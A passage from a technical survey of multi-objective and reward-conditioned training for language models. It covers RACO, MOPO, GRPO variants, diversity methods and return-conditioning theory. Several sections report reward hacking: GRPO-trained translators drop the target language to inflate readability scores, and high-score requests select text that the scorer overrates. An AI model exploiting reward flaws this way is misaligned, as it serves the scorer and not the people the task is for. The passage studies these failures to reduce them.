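Such conflicts are common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Humans labeled which summary in each pair was of higher quality, and the shorter one was labeled more concise. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. Keeping only the pairs on which all labels agree would discard most of the data, including every example of a tradeoff.

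The RACO method changes how training combines the losses. Suppose a model has two parameters. The change that most improves quality is (1, 0), and the change that most improves conciseness is (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for conciseness, the weighted average is (0.7, 0.2). Its effect on conciseness is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.15, so this step makes conciseness worse. RACO adds a correction of limited size that favours the property that would gain least. With a limit of 0.4 times the length of the original step, the new step is (0.57, 0.46). Conciseness improves by 0.18, and quality improves by 0.57 instead of 0.70.

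RACO also caps each property's share of the correction at the user's weight for it. Without this cap, the correction favoured the less important property too strongly. The method can't help when two changes are exact opposites, as they are for A and D alone, so it needs other pairs in the batch to find a direction that improves both properties.

On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, RACO gave better tradeoffs between quality and conciseness than weighted DPO losses or AMoPO, another method that uses only pairs. The evaluation measured how much more probability the models gave to the winning summaries in held-out pairs, but did not test the summaries the models write.

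Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge written answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, with harmlessness taking priority. RACO won 53% to 77% of judgements when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and 47% to 71% at equal weights, depending on the model and the rival method. The percentages are consistent with 166 judgements for each win rate, so results within about four points of 50% could easily be due to chance.

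### Setting minimum levels

A developer may know that at least 70% of readers should find the text free of repetition, but have no idea what weight would achieve that. Constrained methods accept the requirement directly. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, developed one called MOPO. It maximises a primary property, minus a KL penalty of strength τ, while the average of every other property must reach a set minimum. The best policy is

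π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp([p(y) + λ · q(y)] / τ).

Here p(y) is the chance that an annotator prefers y on the primary property, and q(y) is the same chance for a secondary property. MOPO raises λ while the secondary property is below its minimum and lowers λ when it is above. It then trains the language model with a form of reward weighting, imitating outputs weighted by how much more likely the best policy is to write them.

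Applied to the four museum texts with τ = 0.1, and with the scores in place of the preference chances, the method gives these results:

| Minimum for "free of repetition" | λ | Chance of A | Chance of D | Average plausibility | Average freedom from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 14% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The minimum applies to the average, so one reader in seven still gets text A, which is repetitive. The same is true of the limits on answer length that Agnihotri and colleagues tested, since they report that the mean length stayed within the required range.

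They argue that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front, but by the formula, each minimum corresponds to some weight, here 0.4 for every 1 on plausibility. In this setting, the method's practical benefit is finding the weight for the developer.

MOPO applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate of the secondary property, because an estimate from limited data may be too high. It also regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained, and resets the minimum to a fraction of the level that version reached. This avoids guessing an achievable minimum but weakens the guarantee, since three resets with a fraction of 0.9 could in principle let the level fall to 73% of where it started.

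Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with other methods on three properties, using a 7-billion-parameter model. PARM steers the model's token choices with a reward model that takes the user's weights as input.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs only | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
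| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat RiC and MODPO on all three properties, but PARM was more harmless than MOPO. In tests with two properties on five models, MOPO usually scored highest, though PARM matched or beat it in a few cases. MODPO scored low here but did well in its own paper, which is a reason to be cautious about any single comparison.

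*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) adds to the theory with a method that fits a reward to each set of pairs and then solves for λ directly. The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The error also depends on how well the data covers the outputs the final policy would write. The method can compute from the data how far the result might fall short of its minimum levels.

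### What each method needs

The methods differ in how accurate the scores must be. Filtering requires only that each output fall on the right side of a threshold, and reward tokens based on bins require only a roughly correct order. Weighting depends on the size of the scores. Overrating an output by one standard deviation multiplies its weight by 7.4 at β = 0.5, but by only 1.2 at β = 5. A low β therefore suits an accurate scorer, since it magnifies scoring errors.

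| Method | Data and compute | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | One pass over the outputs that remain | Good outputs are plentiful |
| Advantage weighting | An estimate of the expected score for each prompt, then a pass over the better outputs | Quality is uneven and one balance is enough |
| Conditioning | A pass over outputs of every quality | Good outputs are scarce, or users want different balances |
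| Token values | Extra networks in training and in use | Early words largely decide the outcome |
| MODPO | Pairs for one property, reward models for the rest, one run per balance | Preference data and good scorers already exist |
| RACO | Pairs labelled for every property, one run per balance | No trustworthy scorer exists |
| Minimum levels | Pairs labelled for every property, with good coverage | One property has a required standard |

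The choice between advantage weighting and reward tokens has the least evidence to guide it. Hu and colleagues did not test weighting by advantage, and their weak setting for β may have made weighting look worse than it is. Baheti and colleagues left Quark, a reward-token method, out of their experiments because it requires extra data processing.

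## Online reinforcement learning with several rewards

A fixed dataset provides no scores for new kinds of answers. If the scorers are fast enough to run throughout training, the model can generate new outputs at every step and learn from their scores. The usual way to train for several properties is then to maximise a weighted sum of the scores with PPO or GRPO.

GRPO works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
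2. The reward functions score every output, and the program adds up each output's weighted scores.
3. Each output's advantage is its total minus the group's average total, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. A limit on each update and a KL penalty keep the model from changing too fast or too far.

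PPO differs mainly in step 3, where a second network predicts the expected reward. Both methods train the model to avoid bad outputs, whereas reward-conditioned training teaches it to imitate them when given a low reward label.

### One model per reward

Training on a weighted sum of rewards requires a new run for every set of weights. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one model per reward with PPO, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters using weights that the user can choose after training.

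A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good models could produce a bad one. The method works only if the mixture scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for factual accuracy, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. An equal mixture must then score at least 0.6 on both. Rame and colleagues argue that this condition holds when the models start from the same pretrained parameters and fine-tuning changes those parameters only slightly. The condition fails for models trained from scratch.

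They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised news articles and Reddit posts. The mixtures, which needed only two training runs, scored above the straight line between the two specialists and formed nearly the same front as many weighted-sum runs. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the weighted sums, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176 for the mixtures and 1.186 for the weighted sums.

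### What GRPO loses by adding the scores first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO can give very different groups of outputs the same advantages. In its example, each group has two outputs, and an output earns one point for a correct answer and another for the right format.

| Worse output | Better output | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither point | Format only | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
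| Neither point | Both points | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Format only | Both points | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

In the middle row, the better output is better in two ways, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = Σ wᵢ · (rᵢ − group average of rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of rᵢ).

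It then rescales the results over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO can still give different outputs the same advantage. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one property and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They write that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages. But under their formula, the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first property and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so all three advantages are zero when the properties have equal weight.

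A second problem arises when one reward varies more than another. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √(1 + 25), or 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then follows the second reward almost exclusively, even if it varies more only because of the units used to measure it. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but omits the final rescaling, and both correlations become 0.71.

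### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy by comparing the output with a reference translation, and the other measured readability. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2.

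| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO got high readability scores by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by avoiding Japanese. One output, a simple English sentence about technology, scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

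The researchers also added a large penalty to the reward for text that wasn't Chinese. This cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate against the original model from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from a readability score that ignored the language. Normalising the rewards separately weakened the incentive to exploit this flaw but did not remove the flaw itself.

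In another test, the researchers measured each reward's average and spread once, before training, and used those fixed values throughout. This worked almost as well, so putting the rewards on a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating that scale for every group. However, fixed values may suit some kinds of text better than others, because the rewards' averages and spreads differ between them.

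When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can leave the model almost unchanged. On general instructions, one reward model gave higher scores to long answers, while a second reward gave higher scores to answers of the reference length. A Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO scored 5.51 and 0.44 on the two rewards, compared with 5.55 and 0.42 for the original model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, although training then has little benefit.

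### How much separate normalisation helps

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups that differed only in format probably produced updates too small for the model to learn the format.

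GDPO's format score may also be unreliable. The number of steps GDPO needed to learn the format varied widely between runs, and in the SMOPD experiments, the GDPO-trained model of the same size rarely followed the format.

On mathematics, the second reward was for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a set of competition problems. In the last two rows, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

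| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Models learn to keep answers short much more easily than they learn mathematics. With both methods, a smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made it follow the length limit less closely. Making the length reward depend on correctness worked better, and also made the effect of the weights more predictable.

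GDPO's near-perfect control of length probably comes from penalizing failures more heavily when they are rare. If only one answer in a group of 16 is too long, its length advantage is −3.75, compared with about −1 for each long answer when there are eight.

The accuracy gains are less certain. AIME has 30 questions, so the gap of 4.4 points in the last two rows is just over one question. On the four other mathematics tests, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.6 points of each other with the ordinary length reward, and GDPO led by 0.2 to 3.0 points with the conditional one. In a programming experiment with three rewards, programs from both methods passed about the same share of tests, but the share of programs that failed to run was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower with GDPO, which also produced fewer answers that were too long.

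Other developers have adopted GDPO quickly. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to train a model that turns music into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

### Why maximising reward narrows the outputs

Better normalisation doesn't stop a model from giving everyone the same answer. Suppose a model explains the taxi answer by the museum's location 90% of the time and by the length of the trip 10% of the time, and both explanations get the same reward. The model can drop the second explanation without losing any reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) that putting all the probability on one of several equally good outputs is an optimal solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement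 Learning* (2026) also traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that too little exploration or too weak a penalty doesn't fully explain it.

A KL penalty helps less than one might expect. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, the odds of output a against output b are

[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for any β, so the rare explanation remains rare. If the rewards differ slightly, a small β makes the higher-scoring explanation nearly certain. For example, if the explanation by location scores 0.05 more, its probability rises to 94% at β = 0.1 and to 99.9% at β = 0.01.

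GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good outputs that the original model rarely writes. Adding β · log 9 (0.22 at β = 0.1) to the reward for the rarer of two equally rewarded explanations makes both equally likely. They report more variety without a loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

Real networks can narrow further than the formula predicts. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, the ideal policy at a small β keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β then favours a narrow policy. Suppose a varied policy is correct 95% of the time and has a divergence of 0.5 from the original model, while a narrow one is always correct and has a divergence of 3. At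 β = 0.1, the varied policy has the higher penalised score, 0.90 against 0.70. At β = 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher, 0.97 against 0.945.

A stronger penalty also has drawbacks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output variety kept falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. If the original model is weak, staying close to it also means keeping its mistakes.

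### Choosing unusual answers as examples

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, encourages varied answers to the same prompt by changing which pairs of answers DPO learns from. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would then use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the most unusual answer among those scoring near the top as the preferred one, and the most typical among those near the bottom as the rejected one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 30%, DivPO chooses the preferred answer from those that score at least 0.7.

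In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for random characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 characters with each model and measured variety as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid characters.

| Training | Average variety | Valid format |
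|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, offline | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online training made DPO's loss of variety worse, because the model was trained on its own increasingly uniform text. Online training with DivPO increased variety. These DivPO runs used word frequency to decide which answers were unusual, so the training goal was almost the same as the test measure.

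In another experiment, models listed five words for a story with a given title. Over 16 attempts at "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words and included "witness" 11 times, while the DivPO model used 58 and none more than five times. Their average quality scores were identical for that title. Over all the test titles, DivPO at the 30% threshold produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. A higher threshold increases variety but lowers quality further.

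### Multiplying quality by diversity

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, since answers can express the same idea in different words. Their online method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning.

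Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. If all four have a quality of 0.9, the two "bug" jokes get a reward of 0.6 and the others get 0.9. A joke that differs from all the others but has a quality of 0.1 would still get only 0.1.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each. The table gives the win rate against a fixed rival, as judged by GPT-4o and corrected for length.

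| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

GRPO improved quality but removed more than half of the original variety. DARLING restored the variety and had the best win rate. Unlike ordinary GRPO, DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation. With that division added back, DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers and a win rate of 51.6%, so leaving it out accounts for more than half of DARLING's lead over ordinary GRPO on both measures.

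Li and colleagues explain that when a reward model gives several answers nearly equal scores, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies noise. Removing the division made little difference in their mathematics experiments, where an automatic check marked each answer right or wrong, but it stopped Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model from learning its format. Whether to divide therefore seems to depend on the rewards. GDPO's separate normalisation could also magnify the noise in a reward, but none of the GDPO experiments described above used a learned reward model.

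DARLING's variety score isn't fully independent evidence, because the classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human judgements. Mathematics provides a better check. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt after training with DARLING, compared with 23.4% after GRPO and 14.3% before training. The chance of at least one correct solution in 128 attempts was 61.0% after DARLING, 53.4% after GRPO and 50.2% before training. GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while DARLING also extended the range of problems it could solve.

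Measuring diversity by wording instead of meaning gave worse results. When the diversity score was the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the single-attempt rate fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. The model had learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Adding the quality and diversity scores gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, nearly as good as multiplying them, but only after the researchers put both scores on the same scale.

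Training a model to give more varied answers can also make it worse at following instructions. One user asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without reasons. The original Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four attempts but added several sentences of reasons each time.

Research on the problem continues. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes conditioning the model on different modes, or types of answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) proposes using replay to address the problem in reasoning models.

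### Reward tokens inside GRPO

A lack of variety also slows GRPO. If a model completes a task 95% of the time, all five attempts in a group succeed with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, and every advantage is then zero. *RC-GRPO* avoids this by giving each attempt a high-reward or low-reward token at random during RL, with equal chances. If the success rate stays at 95% with the high-reward token but falls to 5% with the low-reward token, only 6% of groups have five identical results.

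In the fine-tuning stage before RL, the model learns what the tokens mean from equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. GRPO then rewards success under either token, which should gradually reduce the difference in the model's behaviour between the two. The KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model counteracts this.

The researchers tested each stage separately on tasks that require several rounds of tool calls, such as moving and searching files. An attempt succeeded only if it made every required call and left the system in the correct final state. The test set had 80 tasks, so each one counted for 1.25 percentage points of the score.

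| Fine-tuning | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| SFT | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| SFT | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Reward-conditioned | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Reward-conditioned | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

After reward-conditioned fine-tuning, using the tokens during RL helped Qwen solve nine more tasks and LLaMA two more. After ordinary SFT, using them led Qwen to solve two fewer tasks and made no difference for LLaMA, as expected when a model has never learned what the tokens mean. The largest gain, nine tasks, is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two models' results are treated as separate samples.

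Most of the improvement came from the first stage, where the two methods received different amounts of training. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning made five passes over 1,440 examples, while SFT made two passes over 720. The listed batch sizes for RL also differ, at 256 for RC-GRPO and 64 for the GRPO baseline. Some of the gains may therefore come from more training.

The evidence for the mechanism is weak too. The paper measures variety as the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group, and reports 3.58 for the full method and 3.46 for GRPO from the same starting point. But with groups of five and a reward of either 0 or 1, this gap can't exceed 2.5. The figures may be extremes over whole batches, which wouldn't show how varied each group was.

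The trained Qwen model also outscored the closed models in the comparison, the best of which, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 61.25%. The researchers used those models through an API without fine-tuning them, whereas they trained Qwen on 720 tasks from the same benchmark. The result shows the value of training on a specific kind of task, but not that a 7-billion-parameter model is the better agent in general.

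RC-GRPO's tokens mainly help with training, since the finished model always gets the high-reward token. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead lets users set a risk level, α. Its online method gives the policy this level and trains it to raise the average reward of the worst α share of its answers. With ten answers and α = 0.2, only the worst two count, so excellent answers can't make up for a harmful one. Each training step draws new risk levels, and a second network learns the cut-off. The model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for fixed risk levels, though the main experiments used a language model with only 70 million parameters.

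## When the requested scores cannot be delivered

A user can ask a reward-conditioned model for any score, but the model may not be able to deliver it. More data or a larger network would fix some of these failures, but others would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training.

### When a request works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request. They consider a task of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a model that has learned exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested total. Their theorem has three conditions:

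- Return coverage: from every starting point, the requested total occurs in the training data with a probability of at least α.
- Near-determinism: the same action in the same situation has the same result, except with a probability of at most ε.
- Consistent targets: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward that the step earned.

Under these conditions,

average requested total − average obtained total ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

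If chance plays no part, ε is 0 and the model delivers the requested total, however rarely that total occurs in the data. Otherwise, the shortfall can be larger when the requested total is rarer. For a task of five steps with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.175 if one attempt in five earns the requested total. If only one in 250 does, the limit rises to 6.3, which exceeds the five points available and so guarantees nothing.

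Value-based methods, which estimate the future reward of each action, can find good policies without a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target score, though they have other requirements.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Suppose a coding agent can either run its tests before submitting a program or skip them. Running them takes time and always earns a score of 0.9. Skipping them earns 1 if the program happens to work and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers follow an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues with ε = 0.1, but the coding story is invented.

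| Action | Share of the data | Chance of scoring 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 50% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Skip the tests | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |

A user who wants the best result asks for 1. Every attempt in the data that scored 1 skipped the tests, so the chance that the agent skips them is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.

The agent always skips the tests and averages a score of 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would make it always run them, but the user would have to know that 0.9 is the better request.

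Sometimes no requested score makes the model reliably choose the best action. In another of their examples, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. When the user asks for 1, the model chooses each action half the time, because each accounts for half the successes in the data (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). It averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.9. When the user asks for 0, the model chooses the good action about 1% of the time.

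Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identified the general rule that conditioning can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no information about how chance events turned out. A score of 1 breaks this rule in the coding example because it reveals that the untested program worked. More data doesn't help. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, a model conditioned on scores did no better with 5 million frames of play than with 5% of them.

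ESPER addresses this problem by conditioning on an average score. It sorts past attempts into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was, then labels each attempt with its group's average. To keep luck out of the groups, a second network predicts what the environment will do next, and training penalises any grouping that improves its predictions. In the coding example, the attempts that ran the tests would get the label 0.9 and the others 0.1. Requesting the highest available score would then lead to the better action.

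The table shows each method's best average result on three tasks, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is a value-based method.

| Task | Conditioning on the score | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent partly random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gap in Connect Four is uncertain because Paster and colleagues also write that the score-conditioned model couldn't average more than 0.2. ESPER needs a network that predicts the environment fairly well, and its results depend on which grouping it finds.

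Sampling new attempts and retraining, as Quark does, can fix the problem or make it worse. Suppose each round trains only on new attempts made with a requested score of 1. In the example with the good and bad actions, the good action's share rises from 10% to 50%, then to 90% and 99%. In the coding example, every new attempt skips the tests, so the better action disappears from the data after one round.

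*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of loop reaches the best policy when the environment is deterministic and, under some further conditions, stays close to that policy when the environment is nearly deterministic. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden change in performance. The proofs cover tasks with a finite number of situations and ignore errors from neural networks and limited data.

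### What counts as chance in text

A language model samples its tokens at random, but this is not chance in the theorem's sense, because the tokens are the model's actions. Nothing outside the model intervenes between one token and the next, so if the scorer always gives the same text the same score, a single response meets the near-determinism condition exactly. It also meets the condition on targets, because the only reward comes at the end and the label stays the same throughout.

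Coverage is harder to achieve because the data must contain the requested score for every prompt, not just some. In the earlier toxicity example, no continuation of the angry argument reached Quark's top bin, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to that prompt, even though a fifth of the whole pool carries the top token.

An agent that works over several turns faces both problems. A customer's mood, a changed web page or a failed connection can decide the score, and Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example of a task that involves chance. An agent trained on customer ratings might learn to give a careless reply because the customer who received it happened to be cheerful and rated it highly.

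The tool-use tasks in *RC-GRPO* probably don't test how reward conditioning handles unpredictable outcomes. The benchmark checks each attempt by replaying a reference set of tool calls and comparing the final states, which works only if the tools behave predictably. Results on such tasks may not carry over to agents that deal with real people. The standard benchmarks for offline RL, mostly simulated robots and Atari games, have the same limitation.

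### High scores that rarely occur together

Without chance events, rarity would not harm an ideal model, but real models learn from limited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a second bound, on how far a trained model falls short of the ideal one. This bound grows in proportion to 1/α. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, get the same rate for their own method but suspect a better proof would give a faster rate.

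Asking for several properties at once makes α small very quickly. MaRio has three properties with five bins each, plus correctness. If the properties are independent and half the answers are correct, the share of outputs with every top token is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

A pool of 10,000 outputs would contain only 40 examples of what users ask for. The second bound allows a shortfall 50 times as large as for a single property with five bins. The share of such examples is slightly higher in MaRio's first pool, at 0.8%, because that pool contains only correct answers from GPT-3. But with five rationales per question, only about 4% of questions would have even one example with every top token.

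The share also depends on whether the properties conflict. The table assumes that two scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation between the two scores | Outputs in the top fifth on both |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% |

Separate reward tokens may reduce the problem if the model combines them well, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the first theorem to two scores at once, but requires the requested pair to occur together in the data.

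Long tasks cause the same shortage. In one example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which has H steps and no randomness in the environment, the requested total must be above H/2 for the model to choose the better first action. At most one attempt in 10^(H/2) reaches such a total, which is one in 100,000 for ten steps and one in 10 billion for twenty. A value-based method avoids the problem because the useful steps can come from different attempts in the data.

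The usual remedy is to sample new outputs from the model. If the model produces the rare combination in 5% of its outputs when asked for it, 2,000 new outputs will contain about 100 examples instead of eight. RiC does this in its online rounds.

Sampling can't supply successful training examples if the model never succeeds, as with LLaMA-3.1-8B before fine-tuning in *RC-GRPO*. *RC-GRPO* therefore took its successful examples from the benchmark's reference solutions and used the model's own exploration only for failures. During RL, it drew the high-reward token as often as the token occurred in the fine-tuning data, so that the model wouldn't face an unfamiliar mix of requests. Because the successes and failures came from different sources, the tokens may partly teach the model to imitate each source's style.

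### Scores that contain errors

Even if the model delivers the requested score, the text may be worse than the score suggests. Suppose the measured score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. For outputs with a given measured score,

expected true quality = measured score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variance, an output that measures two units above average has an expected quality only one unit above average. If a unit is one standard deviation of true quality, only about 8% of such outputs are truly two or more units above average. Asking for a very high score therefore selects for both good text and text that the scorer overrates, which is one way reward hacking arises.

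If the scorer gives the same text a different score each time, a developer can detect the shortfall by scoring the model's new outputs. If it consistently overrates certain texts, the new outputs still get the requested score and the developer sees no shortfall. Consistent overrating may partly explain why RiC's scores dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues rescored its answers.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the error. With four judges whose errors are independent, an average score two units above the mean corresponds to an expected quality of 1.6 units above the mean, instead of 1 with a single judge. Judges trained on similar data share some errors, so averaging them helps less.

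Averaging verdicts across readers removes luck from the labels but makes the best labels rarer. In the museum example, where one random reader labelled each explanation, requests for "free of repetition" succeeded 50% of the time. If each explanation were labelled with the whole panel's average verdict instead, a request for 0.9 would make the model write C every time, and 90% of readers would approve. But the requested label would then occur in only 10% of the data, down from 27%.

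### Requests beyond the data

Users of Quark and MaRio can't ask for more than the top bin. RiC writes the requested scores as numbers, so users can ask for a score that no training example has. Yang and colleagues report that when they trained on one reward, the obtained reward rose with the requested one, and suggest this might continue beyond the range of the data.

Tests on simulated robots are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained RvS, Emmons and colleagues' simple score-conditioned network, on recordings of differing quality. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert, and the requests are percentages of that range. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "replay" recordings come from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" recordings combine medium recordings with an expert's.

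| Recordings | Request 70% | Request 90% | Request 110% | R²CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 | 100.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |

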